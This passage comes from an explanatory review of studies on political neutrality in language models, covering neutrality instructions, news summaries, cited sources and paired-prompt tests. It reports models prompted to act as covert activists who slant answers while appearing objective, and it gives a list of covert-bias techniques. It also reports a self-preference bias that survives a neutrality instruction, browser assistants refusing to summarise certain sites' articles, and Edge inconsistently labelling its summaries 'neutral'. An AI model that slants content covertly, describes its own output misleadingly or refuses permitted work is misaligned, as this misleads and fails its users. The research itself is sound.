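A neutral answer can also get low approval because some readers dislike seeing their opponents' views included. On abortion, approval among participants on the conservative side was 26 points out of 100 lower for the balanced answer than for the one that argued their case. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". Participants complained of false balance more often about balanced answers than about the usual ones, though they seldom strongly disliked either. All 20 issues were disputes about values, but on a factual question, such as whether vaccines are linked to autism, the same instruction would give a paragraph to the claim of a link even though the evidence doesn't support it.

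Besides approval, Stray and colleagues asked participants to rate whether an answer was biased, whether it was fair, how well it summarised the issue and whether it included their own view. The ratings correlated so strongly that each question gave a similar result. The researchers take this as a reassuring sign that they measured something stable, but it is a problem for anyone trying to tell whether a model has reduced its framing or only hidden it. People seem to judge whether an answer includes their view largely by how much they like the whole text, even though the question sounds like a test of which points the answer includes.

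### Applying Wikipedia's neutrality policy

*Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with Wikipedia's editors, who have a written neutrality policy and years of practice applying it. The editors' decisions therefore provide a standard that doesn't depend on what the public likes. The models date from around 2024 and are now of mostly historical interest, but the study is unusual in testing how much the wording of a neutrality standard matters.

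The material came from a collection of passages that editors had rewritten because they broke the neutrality policy. In the first experiment, GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium had to classify passages as biased or neutral. Half were the originals and half were the editors' rewrites, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Each prompt contained either a minimal definition of neutrality, Wikipedia's guidelines, or those guidelines with extra detail on biased language, and some prompts also included ten examples of editors' decisions.

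Average accuracy was 58%, and even the best prompt reached only about 64%. The official guidelines made little difference. In prompts without examples, adding them raised GPT-4's accuracy from 59% to 63% and lowered ChatGPT 3.5's from 57% to 53%, and the differences between prompts were not statistically significant for any model. Each model had its own threshold for calling a passage biased. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 called 83% of the passages biased, while Mistral-Medium missed biased passages more often than it flagged neutral ones. The models' explanations suggested that they relied on simple cues such as highly subjective adjectives.

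In the second experiment, GPT-4 rewrote the biased passages. It removed 79% of the words that editors had removed, but it also made many changes that they had not, including to grammar and style. It added more words than it deleted, whereas editors mostly deleted. Yet crowdworkers who compared the editors' and GPT-4's versions without knowing who had written them considered GPT-4's more neutral 70% of the time and more fluent 61% of the time.

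A rewrite can therefore sound more neutral to the public while departing further from what experts would do. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that the polish of GPT-4's rewrites influenced the ratings. If so, the crowdworkers mistook better grammar for fairness, which would be a mild case of concealment. But the editors' versions weren't perfect either, and the researchers thought that GPT-4 had applied the policy more thoroughly in some cases, so the crowdworkers may sometimes have been right to prefer its rewrites.

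The additions are harder to defend. When a model adds a phrase, somebody has to check that it is true, which isn't necessary when an editor only deletes a word like "disastrous". The crowdworkers had no reason to check. Additions aren't wrong in principle, since removing a frame can require more information, as we saw with "200 people will be saved". But they mean that a rewrite that seems to change only the tone may also change the facts.

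The experiments covered biased language but not due weight, which was sensible because a model can judge a loaded adjective without outside information. Newer models may well do better on these tests, but even a perfect score would show only that a model can recognise and remove loaded language. That is the one change we would expect whether the framing is reduced, relocated or concealed.

### Where a neutral request lands

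Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, used neither readers nor editors as their main standard. They compared each model's neutral writing with its own one-sided writing, in these steps:

1. They chose a model, a language and a topic. With 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics, there were 2,464 such combinations, which they call cells.
2. In each cell, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten in response to neutral requests.
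3. Three other programs, called embedders, turned each passage into a long list of numbers. Passages with similar content get similar numbers.
4. For each embedder, a simple statistical classifier learned to tell the cell's ten passages in favour from its ten passages against.
5. The classifier then estimated the probability *p* that each neutral passage belonged with the case in favour, and gave it a score of 2*p* − 1. The score is +1 for a passage that looks exactly like the case in favour, and −1 for one that looks exactly like the case against.
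6. The researchers put the three embedders' scores on a common scale and averaged them over the ten neutral passages. They call the result the cell's *neutral point*.

Suppose a model writes about Port Ellery's rent cap without being asked to take a side, and the classifier gives a 75% chance that the passage belongs with the case for the cap. The passage then scores +0.5. The score alone doesn't show whether this results from the selection of facts, such as mentioning evictions but not building permits, or from the wording, such as describing tenants in the same warm terms as the case for the cap.

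It also doesn't show whether the passage is neutral by any outside standard, since the same fact may be missing from both the neutral passages and the model's case against the cap. Amayuelas and colleagues claim only to measure consistency, meaning whether a model's neutral writing stays in the same place between its own two extremes.

The neutral requests contained no instruction to be neutral. A one-sided request might be for a news article on climate change "supporting environmental policies", and a neutral request replaced "supporting" with a word such as "about", "regarding" or "concerning". The study therefore shows what happens when users leave their own slant out of the question, but it doesn't test whether adding an instruction improves the answer.

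Neutral points varied widely. The researchers divided the variance, a measure of how spread out the scores are, by source. Only 12% of all the variance was systematic, so the last column of the table multiplies each source's share of the systematic variance by 12% to give its share of all the variance.

| Source of the differences | Share of systematic variance | Share of all variance |
|---|---|---|
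| Language, including effects that differ by topic | 62% | about 7.4% |
| Topic | 26% | about 3.1% |
| Model | 12% | about 1.4% |
| Differences between passages in the same cell | none | 88% |

Language mattered about five times as much as the model. Switching from English to Thai may therefore change the political position of a neutral passage more than switching from Claude to Grok. Languages did not divide simply into left-wing and right-wing, because nearly all the effect depended on the topic. Since each language had only one set of translated prompts, some of the effect may come from the particular translations rather than the language.

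But most of the variance was between passages from the same model, in the same language and on the same topic. Models usually pick words partly by chance, so the researchers had five of the models write the neutral passages again with that randomness turned off. The share of variance within these groups hardly changed, from 87.3% to 86.8%. The ten requests in each group all differed in the type of text they asked for, the aspect of the topic, and the neutral word. Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that the spread comes from how the request was formulated.

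That is probably partly right, but the evidence doesn't account for all of the spread. Effects that a request had on every model explain at most 45.3% of the variance within cells, and the text type, aspect and neutral word together explain just 6%. Other differences may come from how one model responds to a particular combination of words. Some may be measurement error, since the scores correlated only loosely with three human raters' judgments of individual passages (0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.64 between two people). Agreement was much better for averages over a topic.

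In a check especially relevant to neutrality instructions, the researchers replaced one neutral word with another, such as "about" with "concerning", neither of which tells the model to favour anybody. After correction for sampling noise, changing the word moved the neutral point by 0.163 units. That was almost twice the effect of changing the model (0.085), though less than that of changing the language (0.284).

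Anyone who tests only one wording of a neutrality instruction could therefore mistake the effect of that particular wording for the effect of asking for neutrality. A good test would use many versions of the instruction and compare them with harmless additions of similar length. A company whose wording works for questions about immigration in English also has little reason to expect the same result for questions about democracy in Arabic.

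System prompts can move political answers much further when they describe a political outlook. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) placed models' answers on four political scales under system prompts from across the spectrum. On each scale, the prompt explained between 88% and 96% of the differences, and the choice of model less than 3%. The prompts were designed to be far apart, so their large share is expected. The small share for models is more informative, because a model whose answers barely moved under political prompts would have stood out. If an instruction to be neutral changes little, that isn't because system prompts have little effect on political answers.

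### A bias that survived the instruction

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, studied models' bias towards themselves, which is easier to measure than political bias. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash a list of good and bad words and asked them to write one of two model names, such as "GPT" or "Gemini", next to each. When the system prompt identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, it gave the answer that favoured GPT for 94% of the words. When the system prompt identified it as Gemini, it favoured GPT for 0.2%.

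The researchers then repeated the test with an added sentence telling the model to be "neutral" or "neutral and unbiased". This did not change Gemini's preference for whichever model it had been told it was, and it only slightly reduced GPT-4o's.

The results were much the same when models gave advice. In one scenario, an executive asked the model to rate a candidate for a marketing job. The candidate's profile included praise for one AI model and a dismissive remark about another. When GPT-4o was identified as ChatGPT, it gave the candidate who praised GPT an average of 5.17 out of 7 and the one who praised Gemini 4.98. When it was identified as Gemini, it slightly preferred the candidate who praised Gemini. Other scenarios concerned security software and a medical chatbot.

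In the twelve original experiments, the model tended to rate the option linked to its assigned identity above the rival option. A randomly chosen rating of the linked option was higher than one of the rival 65.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Lehr and colleagues repeated six of the experiments with an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased", and the figure was 64.9%. The bias did not change in five of the six. If the two figures covered the same scenarios, the instruction would have removed less than a twentieth of the preference.

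This is a cleaner test than most of the political ones because the outcome is a number, and the model can't make a rating of 5.17 look fairer by choosing calmer words. If the instruction had made the model weigh the evidence differently, the ratings should have moved closer together, but they barely did. So a neutrality instruction can leave a model's judgment almost unchanged.

I would be cautious about applying the result to political answers. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are old models, and the differences in ratings were often less than a quarter of a point. The instruction was also vague, calling for neutrality without specifying that a candidate's taste in chatbots was irrelevant to the job. Lehr and colleagues argue that the bias must be more than role-play, since a model playing an unbiased assistant should have stopped showing it. But perhaps nothing in the task led the model to treat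 this preference as a breach of neutrality. An instruction that named the irrelevant detail might have worked better, much as the instruction to write a paragraph from each side did for GPT-5.4.

### Centrist summaries and uncounted facts

News summaries let researchers study selection directly, because the original article contains the facts that the summary could have included. In *Left, Right, or Center*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) had nine models summarise 1,000 news articles, with equal numbers from the left, centre and right. Each model wrote one summary meant to be faithful to the article, and others from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing perspective. A model judge, Gemini 3 Pro, then labelled each summary as left, centre or right.

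When the prompt asked for a centrist perspective, the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, labelled between 89% and 97% of each model's summaries as centre. The instruction seems to have worked, at least by the midpoint standard, which is the relevant one for a centrist perspective. But the judge often used the centre label elsewhere too. It labelled only 12% of Qwen 3's summaries as left when the prompt asked for a left-wing perspective, and it had called too many full articles centrist in an earlier part of the study. It could recognise open partisanship, since it gave the expected label to 95% of Grok 4's left-wing summaries. The centrist summaries therefore probably weren't openly partisan, but we can't conclude much more than that from the judge's labels.

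The judge labelled each summary without seeing the article, so it could not detect what was missing. If an article contained only facts that favoured one side, a centrist summary could repeat them in even language, and the judge could reasonably label it centre. The label is a poor guide to whether a summary kept the article's slant, since even summaries meant to be faithful matched the original article's label only about 40% of the time, compared with a third by chance.

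Kennedy and colleagues did not count facts, though their material would allow it. A researcher could list each article's findings, decide which side each one supports, and check which remain in the faithful and centrist summaries. No published study appears to have done this with and without a neutrality instruction, either for summaries or for answers to questions.

The closest evidence comes from a test of instructions that don't mention neutrality. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats the Washington Post's experiment and records whether answers contain arguments from the left, the right or both. With the newspaper's system prompt, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments about 80% of the time, as the newspaper had found. Without the prompt, it did so 34% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.8, removing the prompt lowered the figure from 38%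 to 9%. The prompt's word limit explains part of the change. Its instruction not to give "the essay" a title may explain another part, perhaps because essays usually argue for one side, but the differences between versions of the prompt were within the margin of error.

So a prompt with no political content can change which side's arguments an answer includes, and a neutrality instruction could plausibly do so too. But an answer that includes both sides can still favor one. On questions where both parties have substantial support, the post reports that 81% of GPT-5.5's answers, written without the newspaper's prompt, included arguments from both sides. When two newer models scored those answers more strictly, they found at least some preference for the left in 73%. A comparison of the facts in answers with and without a neutrality instruction would therefore have to weigh the facts as well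 as count them.

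## What survives when answers are shortened and their tone is flattened

A model that leaves out most of its material has to rank it first, and a slight preference for one side in that ranking can make a short answer very one-sided. Asking for "just the facts" can shorten an answer as well as flatten its tone, so some of the effect may come from the shortening alone.

### How a word limit magnifies a small preference

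Suppose a chatbot always lists the eight findings about Port Ellery's rent cap in the same order and stops when it reaches its length limit. The first two findings, slower rent rises and fewer evictions, favour the cap. The other six are, in order, the flats that owners withdrew (unfavourable), the share of tenants who spend over half their income on rent (favourable), building permits and rents in uncapped flats (both unfavourable), school moves (favourable) and repairs (unfavourable).

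| Findings that fit | Favourable | Unfavourable | Balance score per finding | Reader's probability that the cap helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | +0.5 | 80% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | +1 | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 67% |

The chatbot ranks the facts the same way in every row, but a short answer includes only the top of the list, and its reader can't see the rest. The chatbot's selection of facts would therefore look even to someone who tested only its long answers and strongly slanted to someone who tested only its short ones.

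A word limit has this effect only if the ranking is consistent. If the ranking varied at random, short answers would still often be lopsided, but they would favour each side equally often.

### Political answers in thirty words

The Washington Post's test, which limited answers to 30 words, shows how one-sided short answers can be. The newspaper used Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's 30 questions, and a reporter marked the phrases in each answer that supported a left-leaning or right-leaning position. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 24 of its 30 answers (80%). Schaul reports that it gave only right-leaning arguments in one, which leaves five with both sides.

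A 30-word answer can include two opposing arguments if both are short. One question was about Citizens United, a 2010 ruling in which the US Supreme Court gave companies more freedom to spend on elections. OpenAI's model answered that the ruling should be reversed, while Google's and Anthropic's models each gave both sides within the same limit. The limit therefore didn't force any model to take a side, but it left little room for a second argument.

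OpenAI told the newspaper that it couldn't reproduce the findings. The online replication discussed in the previous section got similar results with the same prompt, and its author then removed the prompt in stages.

| Condition | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own test | 80% | 43.3% |
| Replication with the full system prompt | about 80% | 38.0% |
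| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Without any system prompt, fringe questions dropped | 15.8% | 0% |

For GPT-5.5, lifting the word limit lowered the share of left-only answers by about 18 percentage points, and removing the other style rules lowered it by another 28. For Claude, lifting the word limit lowered the share by about 21 points, and removing the other rules lowered it by another 7. Length therefore explains only part of the change, and the prompt's mention of an essay may explain some of the rest.

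The last row counts fewer questions, so it doesn't show a further improvement in the answers. It uses the answers written without a system prompt, but leaves out every question on which fewer than 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer or fewer than 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. One of the dropped questions asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. The percentages imply that 19 of the 30 questions remained, and that the other 11 had produced 36 of GPT-5.5's 51 left-only answers. Comparing 80% with 15.8% therefore exaggerates the prompt's effect. The figure to compare with 80% is 34%, because it covers the same questions.

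There is a good case for dropping such questions, since leaving out an argument for conquest doesn't favor one side in a dispute between the two main parties. In the Post's test, only Gemini's answer included such an argument. That answer was the most neutral by the standard of equal space, but it was false balance by most other standards.

Neither the test nor the replication included an instruction to be neutral or to give only facts, so the results are evidence about brevity and style. They are still relevant to "just the facts" because a model can follow that instruction by writing two flat sentences, and GPT-5.5 was most one-sided when it had to be brief. Tests of a neutrality instruction should compare answers of the same length. Otherwise, an instruction that improves the selection of facts but shortens the answer could appear to have no effect or to make the slant worse.

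### What browser summaries keep

Summaries of news articles allow a different kind of test, because we can compare each summary with the original article. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) tested the built-in assistants that summarise web pages in three browsers: Google Chrome (Gemini), Microsoft Edge (Copilot) and Perplexity's Comet. The researchers collected 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets and had each browser summarise every article with its default function, which produced 41,331 summaries. They added no neutrality instruction, and nobody outside the companies knows whether the browsers' own system prompts contain one.

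They then used language models and other classifiers to rate each article and each summary on the same scales. The table shows, for articles with a given feature, how often a summary had less of it.

| Feature of the article | Summaries with less of it |
|---|---|
| Clickbait | 86.6% |
| Personal tone | 72.7% |
| Anger | 56.1% |
| Negativity | 34.8% |
| Ideological bias | 30.8% |
| Fear | 21.2% |

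Summarizing removed clickbait, personal tone and anger much more often than it reduced ideological bias. These traits were measured on different scales, so the exact gaps mean little, but about seven in ten ideologically biased articles had summaries that were no less biased.

Summaries seldom added bias. Xia and colleagues report that 2.6% of neutral articles received a biased summary, but this seems to be the average of the rates for leftward and rightward shifts. Since 94.7% of neutral articles received neutral summaries, about 5% gained a bias in one direction or the other, which is still far below the 30.8%.

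Whether this means that summarising reduces slant depends on what the ratings measure. GPT-5.2 rated ideological bias from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right), with instructions to look at the author's "framing, tone, or evaluative language". The instructions mentioned missing perspectives and facts only as signs of how strong a bias was. GPT-5.2 also rated each text separately, so it couldn't check which of an article's facts were still in the summary.

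The instructions also told GPT-5.2 to ignore views that an author merely quotes, paraphrases or describes. This is sensible for news articles, but it could make summaries look more neutral than they are. Suppose an article calls Port Ellery's rent cap a lifeline and gives the four favourable findings. A summary might begin "The article argues that the cap has been a lifeline" and list the same four findings. Because the summary only reports the article's opinion, a rater could correctly call it neutral, although the selection of facts hasn't changed. The attribution does help readers by telling them that they are getting one author's case.

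Edge sometimes removed even that warning. Where Comet wrote that an article "argues" that blaming Donald Trump for something was misleading, Edge wrote that the article "discusses whether" he was responsible, though it then gave the article's objection. Edge's version sounds more neutral, but it describes an article that takes a side as if it weighed both.

Xia and colleagues also checked accuracy by splitting each summary into sentences and asking GPT-5.5 whether the article supported them. On average, GPT-5.5 judged that the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. Most of the errors were minor, such as attributing one person's claim to two people. But the check doesn't detect omissions, so a summary that reported only four favourable findings from an article with eight findings would get a perfect score.

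### Praise and criticism

The browsers did not treat the parties equally. The figures below are averages over the three browsers.

| Article's stance | Summaries with a more neutral stance |
|---|---|
| Favourable to Republicans | 41.2% |
| Critical of Republicans | 22.6% |
| Favourable to Democrats | 34.9% |
| Critical of Democrats | 33.3% |

To find out why, Xia and colleagues read 20 articles, five of each kind, along with their 60 summaries. They concluded that praise is generally easier to neutralise than criticism. Articles often convey praise through positive framing, selective emphasis or one-sided quotation, which a summary can adjust. Criticism is more often part of the substance. A summary of an article about a senator who broke a promise can drop the word "shameful", but it still has to report the broken promise.

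This can't be the whole explanation, because summaries neutralised praise of Democrats hardly more often than criticism of them. The researchers also noticed that articles critical of Republicans tended to focus on that criticism throughout, whereas criticism of Democrats was more often a side theme in articles praising Republicans. A summary can easily leave out a side theme. Together, the two explanations fit all four figures, but 20 articles are too few to confirm them.

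If the reading is correct, flattening generally removes slant that depends on presentation and keeps slant that depends on which facts the author reported. Some of the surviving criticism is presumably accurate and important, and removing it to make the summary look balanced would mislead readers. But it's impossible to tell from one article whether the author left out an equally serious failing on the other side.

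The percentages also overstate the overall imbalance in two of the browsers. Articles critical of Republicans outnumbered favourable ones by about five to one. The ratio was almost the same in Comet's summaries (5.0) and Chrome's (5.2), because some summaries gained a favourable stance that their articles lacked. In Edge's summaries it rose to 7.2.

Edge stands out in the ratings of ideological bias too.

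| | Left-leaning | Neutral | Right-leaning | Left-leaning texts per 100 right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 21.2% | 60.8% | 18.0% | 118 |
| Comet summaries | 19.4% | 62.7% | 17.9% | 108 |
| Chrome summaries | 16.7% | 67.9% | 15.5% | 108 |
| Edge summaries | 15.8% | 74.8% | 9.4% | 169 |

Edge produced the most neutral summaries, but those that weren't neutral leaned left more often than the articles or the other browsers' summaries did. It toned down 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones. A single Edge summary would usually look fair, and might well be fairer than the article. But someone who read the news through Edge would see about half as many right-leaning texts as the outlets published, and about three-quarters as many left-leaning ones. So a tool can make individual texts more neutral while making the collection more lopsided.

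Edge usually introduced its work as a "clear, concise summary", but in 3.5% of cases it replaced "concise" with "neutral". It did this for 6.6% of summaries of articles favourable to Republicans and 1.9% of summaries of articles favourable to Democrats. Xia and colleagues think Edge may be biased towards toning down pro-Republican content. This uneven use of the label is a reason not to trust a model's own description of an answer as neutral.

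The direction of the shift also depended on the topic, which an average over all topics would hide. Averaged over the browsers, summaries toned down 36% of right-leaning articles on immigration but only 16% of left-leaning ones. On Israel and the Middle East, they toned down 45% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones.

The audit also couldn't cover Breitbart, a right-wing news site, or ZeroHedge, a financial site. The researchers had planned to include both, but the browsers consistently refused to summarise their articles, even though the pages were accessible. A reader who relies on summaries would get none of the content of those articles.

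### Lost hedges and a reversed fire

Shortening a text can also make it more alarming. On average across the browsers, 11.7% of articles that expressed no fear had summaries that did. Xia and colleagues read 70 articles whose summaries were more fearful in all three browsers, and 159 neutral articles whose summaries were all more negative. Because they chose articles whose summaries had shifted in these ways, the cases show how the change happens but not how often.

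The usual cause was lost context. One article had 20 paragraphs on a proposal to send Americans "dividend checks" from savings in government spending, with quotations from both sides and detailed calculations. The summaries opened with the claim that the payments were almost certainly not going to happen. The article supports that claim, but a reader of the summary gets the conclusion without the reasons for and against it.

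In another case, the summaries kept an article's facts and changed only their order. The article first reported that firefighters had brought a fire under control, then explained how it had started. The summaries told the story chronologically, so they opened with the fire breaking out. This put the danger before the good news, even though chronological order seems as neutral as any.

Xia and colleagues attribute the added negativity mainly to a "skewed presentation of source facts", which doesn't require inventing any. This is a small-scale example of relocation, because the wording became plainer while the selection and ordering of facts became less balanced. But the example concerns mood more than politics, and across the whole audit the summaries reduced negativity much more often than they increased it.

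### Asking for fair summaries of several articles

A neutrality instruction has a better chance of improving the selection of facts when a model summarizes several articles from different outlets, because the summary can include facts that a single article leaves out. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) tested this with 742 articles about 181 news events, each covered by at least one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning outlet. The 13 models, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, are far behind today's best.

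The models first summarised each set of articles with a plain prompt. The researchers then tried four prompts meant to reduce bias, and reported the results for a medium-sized model from each family:

- An *instruction* told the model to distinguish facts from opinions, represent different perspectives in a balanced way and favour no political position.
- A *persona* told it that it was an unbiased summarisation assistant.
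- A *structured* prompt listed what to do, such as identifying several sides and pointing out when an article was one-sided.
- A *reference* prompt gave each publisher's political leaning and asked for a neutral tone, with each article's viewpoint represented in proportion.

The instruction is the closest of the four to "just the facts", although it also asks for balance.

The prompts made most models' tone more neutral, as measured by the share of sentences that were neither positive nor negative about their subject. They did not reliably restore coverage of each side. When a classifier labelled each sentence as left, centre or right, the gap between the most and least common labels narrowed in some cases and widened in others.

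The debiasing prompts also failed to restore missing people and organisations. With the plain prompt, the medium-sized models' summaries mentioned only about 8% to 10% of the names in the articles, which is unsurprising when a few hundred words replace up to 5,000. Huang and colleagues found that adding the debiasing prompts lowered this share in all three model families. They suggest that such instructions narrow what a summary covers, though elsewhere in the paper they call the effect small.

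One summary in the study was more neutral in tone than the articles it covered but less balanced politically. The articles concerned Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, whom a judge had sent to jail before his trial. Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani had protested that you jail someone for trying to kill witnesses, "not just talking to witnesses". In the summary, this became a calm statement that Giuliani did not consider Manafort's actions severe enough for jail. The share of neutral sentences rose from 38% in the articles to 44% in the summary. A reader who judged the summary by its tone would have missed the larger change in political leaning, as the left-leaning share fell from 33% to 11% and the right-leaning share rose from 33% to 56%.

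Huang and colleagues picked that example to illustrate the limits of their measures, so it isn't a typical result. Counting names doesn't show whether a summary kept the facts about those people, and a classifier that labels single sentences may mislabel many of them. Even when the articles were evenly divided, the classifier labelled only 4% to 22% of the summaries' content as centrist, compared with the 33% expected from an even split. The models may be biased, or the classifier may rarely use the centrist label.

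The differences among the four prompts fit the earlier results on asking for a paragraph from each side. The structured prompt, which specified what to include, improved tone the least but gave the most consistent results across the fairness measures. The reference prompt made the tone most neutral, but its summaries shared the least wording with the articles. This could mean that the model lost information, or only that it replaced loaded words with calmer ones. The prompt that flattens tone the most doesn't necessarily select information the most fairly.

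The order of the articles in the prompt made no significant difference to the summaries' scores. This is reassuring for anyone who combines several sources, but it doesn't show whether the summaries themselves put one side first.

### Sources chosen before the model writes

When a chatbot searches the web, much of the selection happens before it writes anything. If the search returns pages that favour one candidate, the model can describe them in neutral language and still pass on their slant.

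Before the American midterm elections of 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, examined 168 answers to election questions from seven chatbots and published the results in Politico that September. In 81 of the answers (48.2%), the chatbot cited at least one partisan site that presented itself as local news, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. The Politico article, as quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), describes voters as receiving "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries".

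NewsGuard sells reliability labels for sources, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. A citation also doesn't show how much the site influenced the answer, since the chatbot may have found the same facts elsewhere. But the lack of labels still matters, because a reader who would discount an answer that relied on a campaign's website has no reason to do so when the site's name sounds like a local newspaper.

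NPR found a similar problem in October. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported that ChatGPT cited a network of such sites in 19 answers about important House races, about half of those in the test, while Google's products avoided promoting them. When NPR asked which candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, for having the "Most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon had published 16 stories, all about McCann (Bot Mutiny, *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds*, 2026).

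The statement about McCann's plan may be true, and it contains no loaded language for a neutrality instruction to remove. The slant comes from the source, a site that gives plenty of detail about one candidate and none about his opponents. A model that favours detailed, well-documented claims could therefore favour any candidate with such a site, even without a political preference.

Search engines have this problem too. NPR and NewsGuard compared them with chatbots in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), and found that chatbots failed less often on questions involving false narratives and cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at largely similar rates. But a page of search results shows several sources side by side, while a chatbot combines them into one text in one voice.

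A neutrality instruction might still help at this stage, because the model usually processes it before choosing what to search for. The model could then search for each candidate's position separately, or check who runs an unfamiliar site. Neither audit tested this. A researcher could test it by recording which pages a chatbot opens with and without the instruction, because the finished answer might not show changes in which pages were selected.

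## Slant that shows only when answers are compared

A reader can check every fact and source in a chatbot's answer and still miss some slants, because each answer is defensible on its own and the bias lies in how the model treats one side compared with the other.

Suppose a chatbot writes essays for or against rent caps like Port Ellery's, as the user requests. It ends 60% of the essays in favour with a drawback, but only 30% of the essays against with a benefit. Someone who reads a single essay has little reason to complain, because a closing caveat looks careful and an essay without one looks like what the user requested. Even a researcher who requested ten essays of each kind might learn little, because a gap as large as six caveats to three would turn up by chance about a quarter of the time if the chatbot treated both sides alike. With 200 essays of each kind, the gap would be about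 120 to 60, which is far too large to be explained by chance.

*Paired prompts* are two matched requests from opposite sides of a dispute. An examiner sends both to the model and judges each answer against the other, so nobody has to list every fact an answer could have included. By contrast, evaluations like OpenAI's, which has an axis for asymmetric coverage, score one answer at a time.

Models can write text that looks neutral but slants left or right. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) told four models to act as secret left-wing or right-wing activists who had to seem objective, make no incorrect claims and avoid moralising. Each model then wrote a left-wing and a right-wing answer to requests of the form "Tell me about [topic]". For three of the models, a model judge found that the two versions differed clearly in emphasis,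 sourcing and tone, without open advocacy, on 94% to 99% of topics. For GPT-5.5, the figure was only 12%. The judge saw both versions side by side and knew the instructions, so these figures don't show how many readers would notice the slant in one version alone.

### Anthropic's even-handedness test

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. One pair concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The tasks include persuasive essays, stories, jokes and questions about evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures:

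- *Even-handedness* is whether both requests get similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- *Opposing perspectives* is whether an answer acknowledges counterarguments.
- *Refusals* are answers that decline the task.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. How often a model acknowledged opposing views was a poor guide to how equally it treated the two sides. Llama 4 acknowledged them in 31% of its answers, nearly as often as Grok 4 (34%), yet it was by far the least even-handed. Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.8 acknowledges opposing perspectives substantially more often than Opus 4.7 therefore doesn't show whether the newer model treats the two sides more equally.

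The scores also combine the effects of the model and its system prompt. The Claude models, Grok and Llama ran with their companies' system prompts, and Claude's included instructions to be even-handed. GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic says system prompts can appreciably influence even-handedness, but Gemini scored 97% without one.

Anthropic checked the grader by repeating some of the grading with other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the even-handedness verdicts, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar exercise. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time.

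On a subsample of 250 prompts, the GPT-5 and Claude graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer seemed helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request, while the Claude grader rated such pairs uneven. This matters for neutrality instructions because a grader that counts a neutral tone as equal treatment will miss a model that argues one side's case and politely sidesteps the other's.

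The scores have since risen almost to the maximum. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), Anthropic announced in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each scored 99%. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site, found no report of how many pairs were used, who or what graded them, or the margin of error. It ran 36 mirrored pairs through Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and a judge from another company rated between 34 and 36 of them even-handed. This is consistent with a high score but can't confirm 99%, since even 36 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of about 92%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 adds only that the model was slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5.

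A score of 99% also depends on what the grader checks. Anthropic acknowledges that fewer models will pass a test that compares more aspects of their answers, and says it chose a middle course.

Most people don't ask chatbots for matching persuasive essays. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on a one-week sample in which about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues, and about 0.01% contained a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. People more often asked questions such as where candidates stood on an issue. An examiner can create a matching question by changing the candidate's name, but the correct answer changes too.

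### Seven kinds of covert bias

Phan and colleagues use the term *covert political bias* for when a model treats counterpart topics unequally without ever openly taking a side. They compare much more than the help each side gets, and they group their list of 38 techniques into seven categories.

| Category | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information selection | 5 | Dwelling on a policy's costs and ignoring its benefits |
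| Framing and emphasis | 8 | Burying an awkward point in the middle of a paragraph |
| Linguistic manipulation | 8 | Writing "the regime" for one government and "the government" for another |
| Agency and causality | 7 | Writing "mistakes were made" about one side but naming the culprit on the other |
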